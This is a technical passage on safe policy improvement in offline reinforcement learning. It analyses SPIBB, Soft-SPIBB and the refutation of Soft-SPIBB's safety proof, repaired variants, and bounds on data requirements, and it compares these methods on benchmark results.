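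The way the benchmark creates its baselines probably helps the relaxed variant. The benchmark starts from the true value of each action under the optimal policy and gives better actions higher probabilities. It then moves probability from the best action to random ones until performance drops to the target. The baseline's rare actions are therefore mostly bad, so dropping them tends to help. Scholl and colleagues describe a later version of the benchmark that partly corrects for this by adding a second goal after creating the baseline. A baseline with a rare but essential action, such as the repair in the machine example, would be a harder test.

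### Choosing the threshold

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents SPIBB as a practical alternative to methods that need many records for every state-action pair. However, the user has to choose a threshold, and the theorem doesn't specify which one to use. A follow-up paper, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), also uses a threshold of 10 because it seemed to offer the best compromise in experiments, but a user with only a fixed dataset cannot run such experiments.

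A threshold of 10 gives limited protection on its own. If the baseline in the three-action example had tried C ten times instead of three, C would no longer be in the bootstrapped set. With probability 0.17, C would succeed at least six times, which would raise its estimate above B's 0.59 and give it all of the policy's probability. SPIBB would then make the greedy learner's mistake in full, because a single extra record can remove the constraint that holds an action at its baseline probability.

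The threshold seems to transfer between problems better than the reward penalty does. Scholl and colleagues tuned both on the random environments and on a task called Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. For both SPIBB and the relaxed variant, the best threshold was 10 on the random environments and 7 on Wet Chicken. The best penalty was 0.05 on the random environments and 40 times as large, 2, on Wet Chicken. Only the penalty has to match the scale of the rewards, because the threshold is a count.

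Scholl and colleagues also test R-MIN, which assigns the worst possible return to every state-action pair whose count is at or below a threshold and then optimises as usual. In the three-action example it would always take B and reach 0.6, slightly more than SPIBB. But if the baseline's route to a goal passes through a state where every action has few records, R-MIN gives that state the worst possible value and avoids the route. SPIBB can keep using the route, because the dataset shows how well the baseline does from that state even when it contains little information about each action separately.

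## Limiting change in proportion to uncertainty: Soft-SPIBB and its failed proof

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB, the rule of Laroche and colleagues, keeps the baseline policy's probability for an action with nine records but treats an action with ten as fully known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces this cutoff with a limit on policy change that tightens gradually as the data get thinner. The new method, Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB in experiments and was presented as provably safe. In *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Scholl (2021) found that the proof relies on an assumption that fails even in very simple environments.

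### An error budget in every state

Soft-SPIBB gives each state an error budget $\epsilon$. Changing an action's probability uses up the budget in proportion to the size of the change and to the error function at that pair, and the new policy has to stay within the budget in every state:

$$\sum_{a} e(s,a)\, |\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)| \le \epsilon .$$

Since the error function shrinks with the square root of the count, changing the probability of an action with 100 records uses a fifth as much of the budget as the same change to one with 4. The algorithm returns the baseline when the budget is zero and the policy of Basic RL when the budget is unlimited. SPIBB is a special case in which the error is infinite for bootstrapped pairs and $\epsilon/2$ for all others. The absolute changes in a state's action probabilities never add up to more than 2, so an error of $\epsilon/2$ imposes no limit.

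Popular methods such as proximal policy optimisation also keep a new policy near an old one, but they restrict a change equally whether three or three thousand records support it. Nadjahi and colleagues add that these methods suit online learning. With a fixed dataset, the methods would be too conservative if they measured distance from the baseline, and would end up at the Basic RL policy if they measured it from the previous round's policy.

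The algorithm is again policy iteration in the estimated model, but in each state it now searches for the probabilities that maximise $\sum_a Q(s,a)\pi(a|s)$ within the budget. It measures the change from the baseline in every round, so repeated changes can't add up to more than the budget allows.

The absolute values make the constraint nonlinear, but a standard trick removes them. The exact version of the algorithm introduces an extra variable $z(s,a)$ for each action and requires

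$$\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s) \le z(s,a), \qquad \pi_b(a|s) - \pi(a|s) \le z(s,a), \qquad \sum_a e(s,a)\, z(s,a) \le \epsilon .$$

Together with the rule that probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. But the algorithm has to solve one for every state in every round, which is slow.

The approximate version, Approx-Soft-SPIBB, starts from the baseline's probabilities and moves probability directly between actions. It takes as much probability as the budget allows from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of error. It then tries the next-best destination, and then the next-worst source. In Scholl's description of the code, each move can use at most half of the remaining budget for the decrease and half for the increase, so some budget may stay unused. The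 method can cycle between policies, so it only accepts an update that raises the estimated value. In a test on a grid, it ran faster than SPIBB and took about twice as long as Basic RL.

### The three-action example with a budget

For a task with continuous states, Nadjahi and colleagues drop the constants from the error function and use $e = 1/\sqrt{N}$. In the three-action example, this gives errors of 0.129 for A, 0.164 for B and 0.577 for C. Moving probability $m$ from A to B uses $m(0.129 + 0.164)$ of the budget, so a budget of 0.1 allows a move of 0.34. Moving probability from A to C has a larger estimated gain per unit moved (0.17 instead of 0.09), but it uses 2.4 times as much of the budget, so moving it to B gives a larger estimated gain for the same budget.

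| Method | A | B | C | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.534 |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.594 |
| Soft-SPIBB, exact, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.568 |
| Soft-SPIBB, approximate, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.563 |
| Soft-SPIBB, exact, $\epsilon = 0.7$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

The approximate version uses some of the leftover budget on C, which SPIBB would never do. With a budget of 0.7, the exact version makes the same mistake as the greedy learner, and to the same extent.

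At $\epsilon = 0.1$, Soft-SPIBB improves less than SPIBB but is also less sensitive to a few lucky records. If C had succeeded in seven of the baseline's ten tries, SPIBB would give C all of the probability and lose 0.134, while Soft-SPIBB would move only 0.22 from A to C and lose 0.022.

The budget limits how much the probabilities change, but a small change in probability can still cause a large change in return. The broken machine from the discussion of SPIBB's relaxed variant is an example. With three recorded repair attempts and 27 steps of waiting, moving the baseline's 10% probability of repair to waiting uses $0.1 \times (1/\sqrt{3} + 1/\sqrt{27}) = 0.077$ of a budget of 0.1. If all three attempts failed, the exact version of Soft-SPIBB stops trying to repair the machine, as the relaxed variant does.

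### The first guarantee: improvement judged by the baseline's values

Nadjahi and colleagues prove two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns the values $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$, which are the expected returns of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the baseline afterwards. It assumes that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimates of these values are off by at most $e_Q(s,a)V_{\max}$ at every pair, where

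$$e_Q(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \log \frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}} .$$

This function lacks the factor $2^{|S|}$, because it bounds the error in one number per pair instead of a whole distribution over next states.

The theorem also needs the new policy to be advantageous over the baseline in the estimated model, which means that in every state

$$\sum_a Q^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s,a)\, \pi(a|s) \;\ge\; \sum_a Q^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s,a)\, \pi_b(a|s) .$$

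In other words, a single step of the new policy followed by the baseline has to look at least as good as following the baseline throughout. A policy that meets this condition and stays within the budget satisfies, in every state,

$$v^{\pi}_{M^*}(s) - v^{\pi_b}_{M^*}(s) \;\ge\; -\frac{\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} .$$

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies in the same environment. Let $d(s'|s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to $s'$ when it starts in $s$. Then

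$$v^{\pi}_{M^*}(s) - v^{\pi_b}_{M^*}(s) = \sum_{s'} d(s'|s) \sum_a Q^{\pi_b}_{M^*}(s',a)\, \big(\pi(a|s') - \pi_b(a|s')\big) .$$

Each true value is its estimate plus an error. The part with the estimates can't be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The part with the errors is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ in each state, because the budget limits it. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the bound.

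The full algorithm doesn't meet the condition, because from the second round on it evaluates actions using the improved policy's values. Suppose that in a first state the baseline can stop and earn 0.5, or continue to a second state. In the second state the right action earns 0.9, but the baseline usually takes the wrong one and earns 0.2 on average. Once the algorithm has improved the policy in the second state, continuing becomes the better choice in the first. But continuing is still worth only 0.2 under the baseline's values, so a policy that continues more often is not advantageous.

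Nadjahi and colleagues therefore claimed Theorem 1 only for versions of the algorithms that stop after one round. Scholl points out that even this claim has a gap. The proof derives $e_Q$ from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent samples. The value in the estimated model is not such an average, because it combines separate estimates for every pair that the baseline might visit later.

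### The second guarantee and the sign of its middle term

Theorem 2 was meant to cover the full algorithms. It drops the condition that the policy is advantageous and goes back to the larger error function $e(s,a)$ for transitions and rewards. In its place it needs Assumption 1, that there is a constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$ such that for every state-action pair

$$\sum_{s',a'} P^*(s'|s,a)\, \pi_b(a'|s')\, e(s',a') \;\le\; \kappa\, e(s,a) .$$

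The left-hand side is the expected error at the next pair when the baseline chooses the next action. The assumption limits how fast uncertainty can grow from one step to the next.

The limit $1/\gamma$ comes from a geometric series. The error in an action's value consists of the one-step error at that pair, plus $\gamma$ times the expected error one step later, plus $\gamma^2$ times the one after that. If each expected error is at most $\kappa$ times the previous one, the total is at most

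$$e(s,a)\,\big(1 + \kappa\gamma + (\kappa\gamma)^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{e(s,a)}{1-\kappa\gamma} ,$$

and the series only converges if $\kappa\gamma$ is below 1. This covers the errors along the baseline's path, and a second term covers the new policy's departures from it.

Theorem 2 then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy within the budget satisfies

$$v^{\pi}_{M^*}(s) - v^{\pi_b}_{M^*}(s) \ge \big[v^{\pi}_{\hat M}(s) - v^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s)\big] - 2V_{\max} \big\| d^{\pi_b}_{M^*}(\cdot|s) - d^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(\cdot|s) \big\|_1 - \frac{(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\kappa\gamma)} .$$

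The bracket is the estimated gain. The middle term measures how badly the estimated model predicts which states the baseline visits.

The published versions of the theorem give this middle term different signs. Nadjahi and colleagues subtract it in both the paper and the poster for *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. Scholl and colleagues add it when they restate the theorem. They also compare the new policy's visits with the baseline's in a single environment, whereas the original compares the baseline's visits in the true environment with its visits in the estimated one.

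The minus sign is correct. The proof writes the true gain as the estimated gain plus two corrections of unknown sign, so a lower bound has to subtract the largest possible size of each. With a plus sign, the guarantee would get stronger as the model got worse. One inequality in the original appendix is reversed at this step, but the final result has the right form. The misprint doesn't affect the criticism by Scholl and colleagues, which concerns the assumption.

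Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\kappa = 1$, the last term is $15{,}600\,\epsilon V_{\max}$, while the tolerated loss in Theorem 1 is $20\,\epsilon V_{\max}$. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows with the cube of the horizon and is weaker than SPIBB's. The proof also equates $R_{\max} + \gamma V_{\max}$ with $V_{\max}$, which holds only if $V_{\max}$ is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, $V_{\max}$ would then have to be 20 instead of 1. When $\epsilon = 0$, the new policy is identical to the baseline, but the theorem still allows for a loss because the middle term remains.

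### A counterexample with two end states

Scholl and colleagues refute Assumption 1 with a very small environment. It has a starting state with a single action, which leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. Suppose the dataset contains $N$ visits to the starting state and $N_i \ge 1$ visits to end state $i$, so that the $N_i$ add up to $N$. The error at each pair is a constant divided by the square root of its count, and the constant cancels when one compares errors. Because $1/\sqrt{x}$ is a convex function, its average over the end states is at least its value at their average count, which is $N/n$:

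$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{N/n}} \;=\; \sqrt{n} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

The expected error at the next step is therefore at least $\sqrt{n}$ times the current error, so the assumption fails whenever $\sqrt{n} > 1/\gamma$. With two end states, it fails when $\gamma > 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. With a discount factor of 0.5, it takes five end states to make it fail. For any discount factor above zero, the assumption fails if there are enough end states, regardless of the dataset or the choice of $\delta$.

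With 100 visits split evenly between two end states, the error is 0.1 at the start and 0.141 afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption requires the error to grow by a factor of less than 1.053, but here it grows by a factor of 1.41. Uneven splits increase this factor further, for example to 1.44 when the visits split 60 to 40.

Even if the error is set to zero in end states, where there is nothing left to estimate, the problem returns when each of these states has one more action with an uncertain reward. The baseline's choices can also have the same effect as random transitions. This happens, for example, when an action always leads to the same state, the data reach that state in no other way, and the baseline picks one of two actions there with equal probability. Each of those two actions then gets half of the visits, so the expected error again grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

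Scholl's thesis also contains a simpler objection. If the dataset is missing some pair that could come next, as is normal when the dataset is small, that pair's error is infinite and the assumption fails. Capping the error at 2, the largest possible $\ell_1$ distance, makes it finite, but a version of the end-state example still violates the assumption.

These environments are not unusual. Scholl and colleagues checked the assumption on the random environments from Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, which used a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

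### What the counterexample refutes

The counterexample shows that Assumption 1 does not hold for every decision process. Theorem 2 is still true when the assumption holds, but the assumption depends on the true transition probabilities, so a user can't check it and has little reason to expect it to hold. Soft-SPIBB therefore has no proof of safety. Simão and colleagues had repeated the claim that it has one, saying only that its bound is looser than SPIBB's.

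The lack of a proof doesn't make Soft-SPIBB unsafe. The environment in the counterexample has only one action in each state, so the new policy must be the same as the baseline and can't do worse. With the broken machine, Soft-SPIBB does fall far below the baseline in one dataset in eight. But this doesn't violate a bound like the one in Theorem 1, because the loss allowed at that budget would be larger than any possible return. The experimental results still stand because they don't depend on the proof.

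### Adv-Soft-SPIBB: a version with a valid proof

Scholl and colleagues repair Theorem 1 and change the algorithm so that the theorem applies. They estimate the baseline's values directly from the data, without a model. For each pair, the estimate $\hat Q_D(s,a)$ is the average of the returns that followed its recorded visits. If these returns are independent, this is the kind of average to which Hoeffding's inequality applies. The new algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, adds one constraint to the budget:

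$$\sum_a \hat Q_D(s,a)\, \pi(a|s) \;\ge\; \sum_a \hat Q_D(s,a)\, \pi_b(a|s) \quad \text{in every state } s .$$

It works like the approximate algorithm but keeps a second running total to ensure the policy remains advantageous according to these estimates. It still uses the estimated model to select the changes that look best.

The proof follows the original one, with $\hat Q_D$ in place of the model's values. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy satisfies in every state

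$$v^{\pi}_{M^*}(s) - v^{\pi_b}_{M^*}(s) \;\ge\; -\frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma} ,$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of a single return. It replaces $V_{\max}$, which bounds only expected returns, because individual returns can be more extreme than their average. The tolerated loss no longer depends on $\kappa$ or on errors in the estimated model.

The assumption of independent returns is restrictive. If a trajectory visits the same pair twice, the two returns share all the rewards after the second visit. Using only the first visit to each pair in a trajectory would avoid this but discard data. In a task that never ends, the dataset may be a single long trajectory in which all the returns overlap to some extent.

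The extra constraint also excludes some good policies, however large the dataset. In the example with two states, the new policy can correct the action in the second state but can never raise the probability of going there, because that move is worth 0.2 under the baseline and more data only confirm this. To raise that probability, a user would have to deploy the partly improved policy, collect new data with it and run the algorithm again.

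In the three-action example there is only one decision, so the extra constraint has no effect and the guarantee is easy to calculate. The 95% margins from Hoeffding's inequality are $1.55/\sqrt{N}$, so a budget of 0.1 in units of $1/\sqrt{N}$ corresponds to a tolerated loss of 0.155. Even the worst policy, always taking C, would lose only 0.134, which is within that tolerance.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the returns vary, so Scholl and colleagues also derive an error function from an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that uses the sample variance. This inequality has the same form as the bound for capped returns in high-confidence policy improvement. The resulting errors are smaller than those from Hoeffding's inequality when the returns vary little and the counts are large, but larger when there are few records.

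### Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB: charging only for increases

The second new algorithm gives up the guarantee in the hope of better results. Like SPIBB's relaxed variant, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB lets the policy reduce the probability of an uncertain action freely. Only increases use up the budget:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\, \max\{0,\; \pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\} \le \epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the three-action example, raising B's probability by 0.6 now uses 0.099 of the budget, so all of A's probability can move to B. The success rate reaches 0.59, about the same as with SPIBB, and the risk is the same as with the relaxed variant. In the broken-machine example, abandoning repairs uses 0.019 instead of 0.077, because only the increase in waiting counts against the budget, and waiting has 27 records.

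### Experiments on random environments and a helicopter

Nadjahi and colleagues tested Soft-SPIBB with a budget of $\epsilon = 2$ on the random environments from the SPIBB experiments. They used the version with a second goal, which is easier to reach and leaves the baseline more room for improvement.

With a good baseline ($\eta = 0.9$), Basic RL and the reward-adjusted method had the highest means, but their worst runs fell below the baseline. Approx-Soft-SPIBB clearly improved on both versions of SPIBB, in the mean and over the worst 1% of runs. The exact version had a slightly higher mean but was slightly less safe, so the results did not justify its running time. The one-round version, the only one for which Nadjahi and colleagues claimed the stronger theorem, was no safer in practice and fell behind on large datasets. This fits the example with two states, since a single round can't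 use improvements further along the path.

Across baselines of different quality, Approx-Soft-SPIBB's performance in the worst 0.1% of runs fell slightly below the baseline only at $\eta = 0.9$ with fewer than 20 trajectories. The best budgets lay between 0.5 and 2. Results changed gradually with the budget, whereas the reward-adjusted method's results change abruptly when its penalty gets too large.

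The second test was the simulated helicopter task, in which neural networks estimate the values and a measure of similarity between states replaces the counts. No theorem covers this setting. The baseline's mean return was 2.30, and its mean over the worst 10% of runs was 1.59. The other methods, each at its best setting, had these results:

| Transitions in the dataset | SPIBB, mean | SPIBB, worst 10% | Soft-SPIBB, mean | Soft-SPIBB, worst 10% |
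|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 | 1.91 | 2.72 | 1.88 |
| 3,000 | 3.19 | 2.37 | 3.23 | 2.38 |
| 6,000 | 3.30 | 2.41 | 3.39 | 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 | 2.46 | 3.61 | 2.69 |

Both methods improved on the baseline at every dataset size, while ordinary deep Q-learning reached a mean of only 0.22 with 10,000 transitions. The soft version's advantage appears only with more data. Each figure comes from 300 training runs, 15 on each of 20 datasets, so the worst 10% may reflect just a few unlucky datasets.

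### Penalising values or restricting policies

Scholl and colleagues divide safe methods into two classes. Methods in the first class lower the estimated values of uncertain actions and then choose a policy without restriction. They include the reward-adjusted method, R-MIN and DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. Methods in the second class don't change the values but restrict which policies the algorithm may return. They include SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, and Scholl and colleagues also place high-confidence policy improvement and robust decision processes here. Robust decision processes fit less well, because they replace each value with its worst case, which also lowers the values of uncertain actions.

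The two classes behave differently in a state where every action has few records. If four actions have three records each, a penalty that depends on the count lowers all four values equally, so the algorithm picks the action whose estimate happens to be highest. A method that restricts policies stays close to the baseline.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, by Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, reports this difference in experiments with 10,000 runs per method. On the random environments with $\eta = 0.9$, the reward-adjusted method and DUIPI had the best means from 20 trajectories upward. Over the worst 1% of runs, the SPIBB family did best on small datasets, while DUIPI did very poorly with fewer than 100 trajectories but better than all the others with more. Restricting policies is therefore not always an advantage. Within the SPIBB family, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB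 came first on both measures, followed closely by Approx-Soft-SPIBB and its Adv version, then the relaxed variant and finally SPIBB.

The Wet Chicken benchmark tests the methods with a baseline that is not derived from the optimal policy. A boat moves on a river, modelled as a 5 × 5 grid, and the reward per step rises from 0 to 4 towards a waterfall. Going over the edge sends the boat back to the start. Turbulence near one bank makes the boat's movements hard to predict, and a strong current near the other pulls it towards the waterfall. The boat can drift, paddle back at half or full strength, or move left or right.

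The baseline heads for the middle of the river and paddles back once there, but it acts at random 10% of the time so that the data contain every action. Its performance is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 43.1 for the optimal one. On the scale used for the random environments, this is $\eta = 0.41$, so there is much more room for improvement.

The reward-adjusted method again had the best mean, ahead of the SPIBB family, while Basic RL and DUIPI had the worst. Scholl and colleagues suggest that DUIPI can't estimate the variances well in this environment. Over the worst 1% of runs, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB did best, followed by the other two soft versions. The reward-adjusted method and R-MIN did worse than these three, and Basic RL performed too poorly to appear on the graph.

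On both benchmarks, the Adv version did almost as well as the original algorithm, so the constraint needed for the proof reduced performance only slightly there. But its guarantee was meaningless at the settings used in these comparisons. Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for performance and used $\delta = 1$, at which the theorem guarantees only that the bound holds with probability at least zero. The budgets of 1 and 2 would also allow losses of 20 and 40 times $G_{\max}$, although two returns can never differ by more than twice $G_{\max}$. Scholl and colleagues separately tested settings with meaningful bounds, which need far larger datasets.

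## How much data the guarantees require

A safety theorem is only informative if its tolerated loss is smaller than the losses that could actually occur. Wienhöft and colleagues try to reduce the number of records that SPIBB needs for this. Their formula for the required count, introduced with SPIBB, can be written as $N_\wedge = C \times L$, with

$$C = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad L_{\text{SPIBB}} = \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} .$$

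The failure probability $\delta$ matters much less than the tolerated loss $\zeta$, because it is inside the logarithm.

### Why the number of states matters

The factor $2^{|S|}$ comes from the Weissman inequality. Its logarithm is $0.69\,|S|$, so the required count grows linearly with the number of states.

The exponent only needs to be the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. Users rarely know this number, and they can't determine it from the data, because a next state that never appears there may still be possible. The formula is therefore written as if every action could lead to any state.

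### Splitting a transition into two-way choices

Wienhöft and colleagues avoid the large exponent by describing the same environment using only two-way draws. Suppose an action leads to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They split this draw into two. The first leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.5 and otherwise to an auxiliary state $x$. The second leads from $x$ to $s_2$ with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and to $s_3$ with probability 0.4. The overall probabilities of reaching $s_2$ and $s_3$ are still $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

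The auxiliary state has only one action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its performance. The data split in the same way. If 100 records contain 48 moves to $s_1$, 33 to $s_2$ and 19 to $s_3$, the first fork sends 48 records to $s_1$ and 52 to the auxiliary state, and the second sends 33 of those 52 to $s_2$ and 19 to $s_3$. The estimated probability of $s_2$ is still $0.52 \times 33/52 = 0.33$.

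An action with $k$ possible next states needs $k-2$ auxiliary states. The new process therefore has at most $|S|^2|A|$ states, but each action has only two outcomes. Replacing $2^{|S|}$ with $2^2$ and counting the extra states gives

$$L_{\text{two-way}} = \log \frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta} ,$$

which grows only logarithmically with the number of states. With four actions, it is smaller than the SPIBB term from seven states upward. Nobody has to build the new process, because it only serves to prove the bound. The algorithm and the dataset stay the same.

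Knowing a limit on the number of possible next states can reduce the data requirement further. If each action in a 100-state problem has at most four next states, using 4 in the exponent of the original formula gives a lower requirement than the two-way version.

### The beta-based bound and its prior

With only two outcomes, Wienhöft and colleagues can also replace the Weissman inequality with a Bayesian calculation. Let $p$ be the probability of the first outcome. If all values of $p$ are equally likely beforehand, then after $k_1$ records of the first outcome and $k_2$ of the second, $p$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $k_1+1$ and $k_2+1$. Write $I^{-1}_q(a,b)$ for the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. The interval for $p$ is widest when the records split evenly, which gives the bound

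$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \left(1 - 2\,I^{-1}_{\delta_T/2}\Big(\frac{N_\wedge}{2}+1,\, \frac{N_\wedge}{2}+1\Big)\right) - \text{estimated gain}, \qquad \delta_T = \frac{\delta}{|S|^2|A|^2} .$$

This formula has a factor of 2 before $I^{-1}$ in the paper's summary table but not in Theorem 4. The table is right, because the interval from $I^{-1}$ to $1 - I^{-1}$ has width $1 - 2I^{-1}$. Without the 2, the bracket could never fall below one half, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the error term would stay above $40\,V_{\max}$ however much data the user collected.

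The uniform prior treats a 1% chance and a 50% chance as equally plausible before any data arrive. The probabilities it assigns also depend on how one describes the transition. A uniform prior at both forks of the example gives $s_1$ an expected probability of 1/2 and the other two states 1/4 each, while a uniform prior over all three-way distributions gives each state 1/3. Wienhöft and colleagues discuss this mismatch in their appendix and argue that the extra prior weight only narrows the interval. But the extra weight can also move the interval away from the observed frequency, which SPIBB uses as its estimate.

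The width of the interval bounds the $\ell_1$ error only if the estimate is in the middle of the interval. When 20 records all have the same outcome, the estimate is at one end, and for 25 states and four actions the chance of an error larger than the formula allows is about 3.6 times the permitted $\delta_T$. This problem disappears at the very large record counts that a useful guarantee requires.

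### A gap in the proof

Both versions of the theorem depend on a step that the published proof does not justify. SPIBB's original proof groups a well-recorded action with everything that follows until the policy has a free choice again. Wienhöft and colleagues treat the auxiliary steps as bootstrapped, so each group includes the whole chain of forks and ends in one of the original next states. There can be up to $|S|$ such next states, but the proof bounds the error as if there were only two.

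The difference can be large. If an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, 1,000 records typically leave an $\ell_1$ error of about 0.25. For 100 states and four actions with $\delta = 0.1$, the two-way formula allows an error of only 0.18. Treating every fork as a separate step doesn't solve the problem, because the errors add up over as many as 99 undiscounted forks, and later forks may have few records.

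The conclusion could still be true. For any value function chosen without using the data, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average next value regardless of the number of next states. But SPIBB computes its policy from the data, so a complete proof would need a further argument.

### From millions of records to a threshold of 20

Taking the published formulas at face value, suppose there are four actions, returns lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$. Then $C$ is 1.28 million, and the formulas require these counts for every state-action pair that the new policy may change:

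| States | SPIBB | Two-way, Weissman | Two-way, beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million | 27 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues report that the two-way formula reduces the requirement by a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of 4.8 there and reach 10 only at about 250 states. They acknowledge that more than 10 million samples per pair is infeasible in practice. If the baseline takes an action on 1% of its visits to a state, collecting 21 million records of that action takes 2.1 billion visits.

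Experiments use thresholds closer to 20. For 25 states and the same settings, a threshold of 20 makes the error term of the SPIBB bound

$$80 \sqrt{\frac{2}{20} \times 24.9} \approx 126 .$$

No loss can exceed 2 when returns lie between −1 and 1. The two-way formulas reduce the error term to 93 and 62, still far above that maximum. On the 25-state grid from the SPIBB experiments, the baseline's performance is 0.4 and rewards are never negative, so no policy can lose more than 0.4. Reducing the original bound's error term to 0.4 would take about two million records per changed pair.

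The bound on the model error is a problem as well as the horizon. At a count of 20, the square root is 1.58, and the largest possible $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions is 2, so the inequality rules out very little even before the factor of 80 converts model error into a loss of return. The estimated gain also cannot exceed 2, which is too small to offset that loss.

### Three benchmarks with matched bounds

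Since the required counts are too high to reach, Wienhöft and colleagues test their formulas indirectly. They choose a threshold for SPIBB, calculate the tolerated loss it implies, and find the lower thresholds at which the two-way formulas give the same loss. They then run SPIBB with all three thresholds. On the 25-state grid with $\delta = 0.1$, for example, a threshold of 100 would fall to 55 with the Weissman version and 27 with the beta version.

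The benchmarks are this grid, the 25-state Wet Chicken river and a 376-state task called Resource Gathering. The baseline for Wet Chicken comes from Q-learning with some randomness, and the baseline for Resource Gathering is the optimal policy, changed to take each other action with probability 0.00001. Wienhöft and colleagues repeated every experiment 1,000 times and measured averages over all runs, the worst 10% and the worst 1%.

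On all three benchmarks, the lower thresholds let SPIBB reach an optimal policy with less data. On the grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original needed. Basic RL fell well below the baseline in its worst runs at several dataset sizes on all three benchmarks.

These results show that SPIBB can work with lower thresholds, but they do not test the new bounds. At a threshold of 100 on the grid, the common error term is 56, so every policy satisfies the guarantee. A user who tunes the threshold could also have lowered it from 100 to 27 without the theorem.

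### A test with meaningful bounds

Scholl and colleagues instead set the parameters so that the guarantees would be meaningful, and measured how much the policies improved. They used Wet Chicken with a baseline that acts at random 20% of the time and has a performance of 29.5. They allowed a loss of at most 8, which guarantees a performance of at least 21.5. Even this guarantee is weak, since a uniformly random policy reaches 20.7.

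Scholl and colleagues could not include SPIBB because its guarantee requires too much data. They calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair at $\delta = 0.05$, but their formula gives about 2.07 million at that setting, and the printed number corresponds to $\delta = 0.95$. The two-way formula would lower the threshold to about 1.2 million, still more than the one million steps in the largest dataset, which were spread over 125 state-action pairs.

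The test therefore covered the variance-based method DUIPI and two versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the variant with the repaired proof. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality and the other uses the Maurer and Pontil inequality. The table shows the mean performance over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, along with DUIPI's own lower bound:

| Steps in the dataset | Adv, Hoeffding | Adv, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
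|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Both Adv versions were safe but improved slowly. With a million steps, the Hoeffding version gained 2.6 in its worst runs, although the optimal policy is 13.6 better than the baseline. The Maurer and Pontil version, which uses a tighter inequality, gained more than twice as much under the same guarantee.

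Guaranteeing a smaller loss requires much more data. When Scholl and colleagues halved the tolerated loss to 4, the worst-run results with a million steps fell to 30.9 and 33.2. Reducing the failure probability $\delta$ to 0.001 instead lowered them less, to 31.9 and 34.9, which is expected because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

DUIPI's bound is the only one in the table that eventually guarantees an improvement over the baseline, but it assumes that the action values follow a normal distribution, ignores correlations between estimates, and approximates how errors spread from one state to the next. Its good results are evidence that these approximations suit this environment with large datasets, but don't prove the bound is valid elsewhere.

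Scholl and colleagues chose the parameters so that each bound should hold in at least 99% of runs, and every bound held in every run. They take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

### Pooling records through known structure

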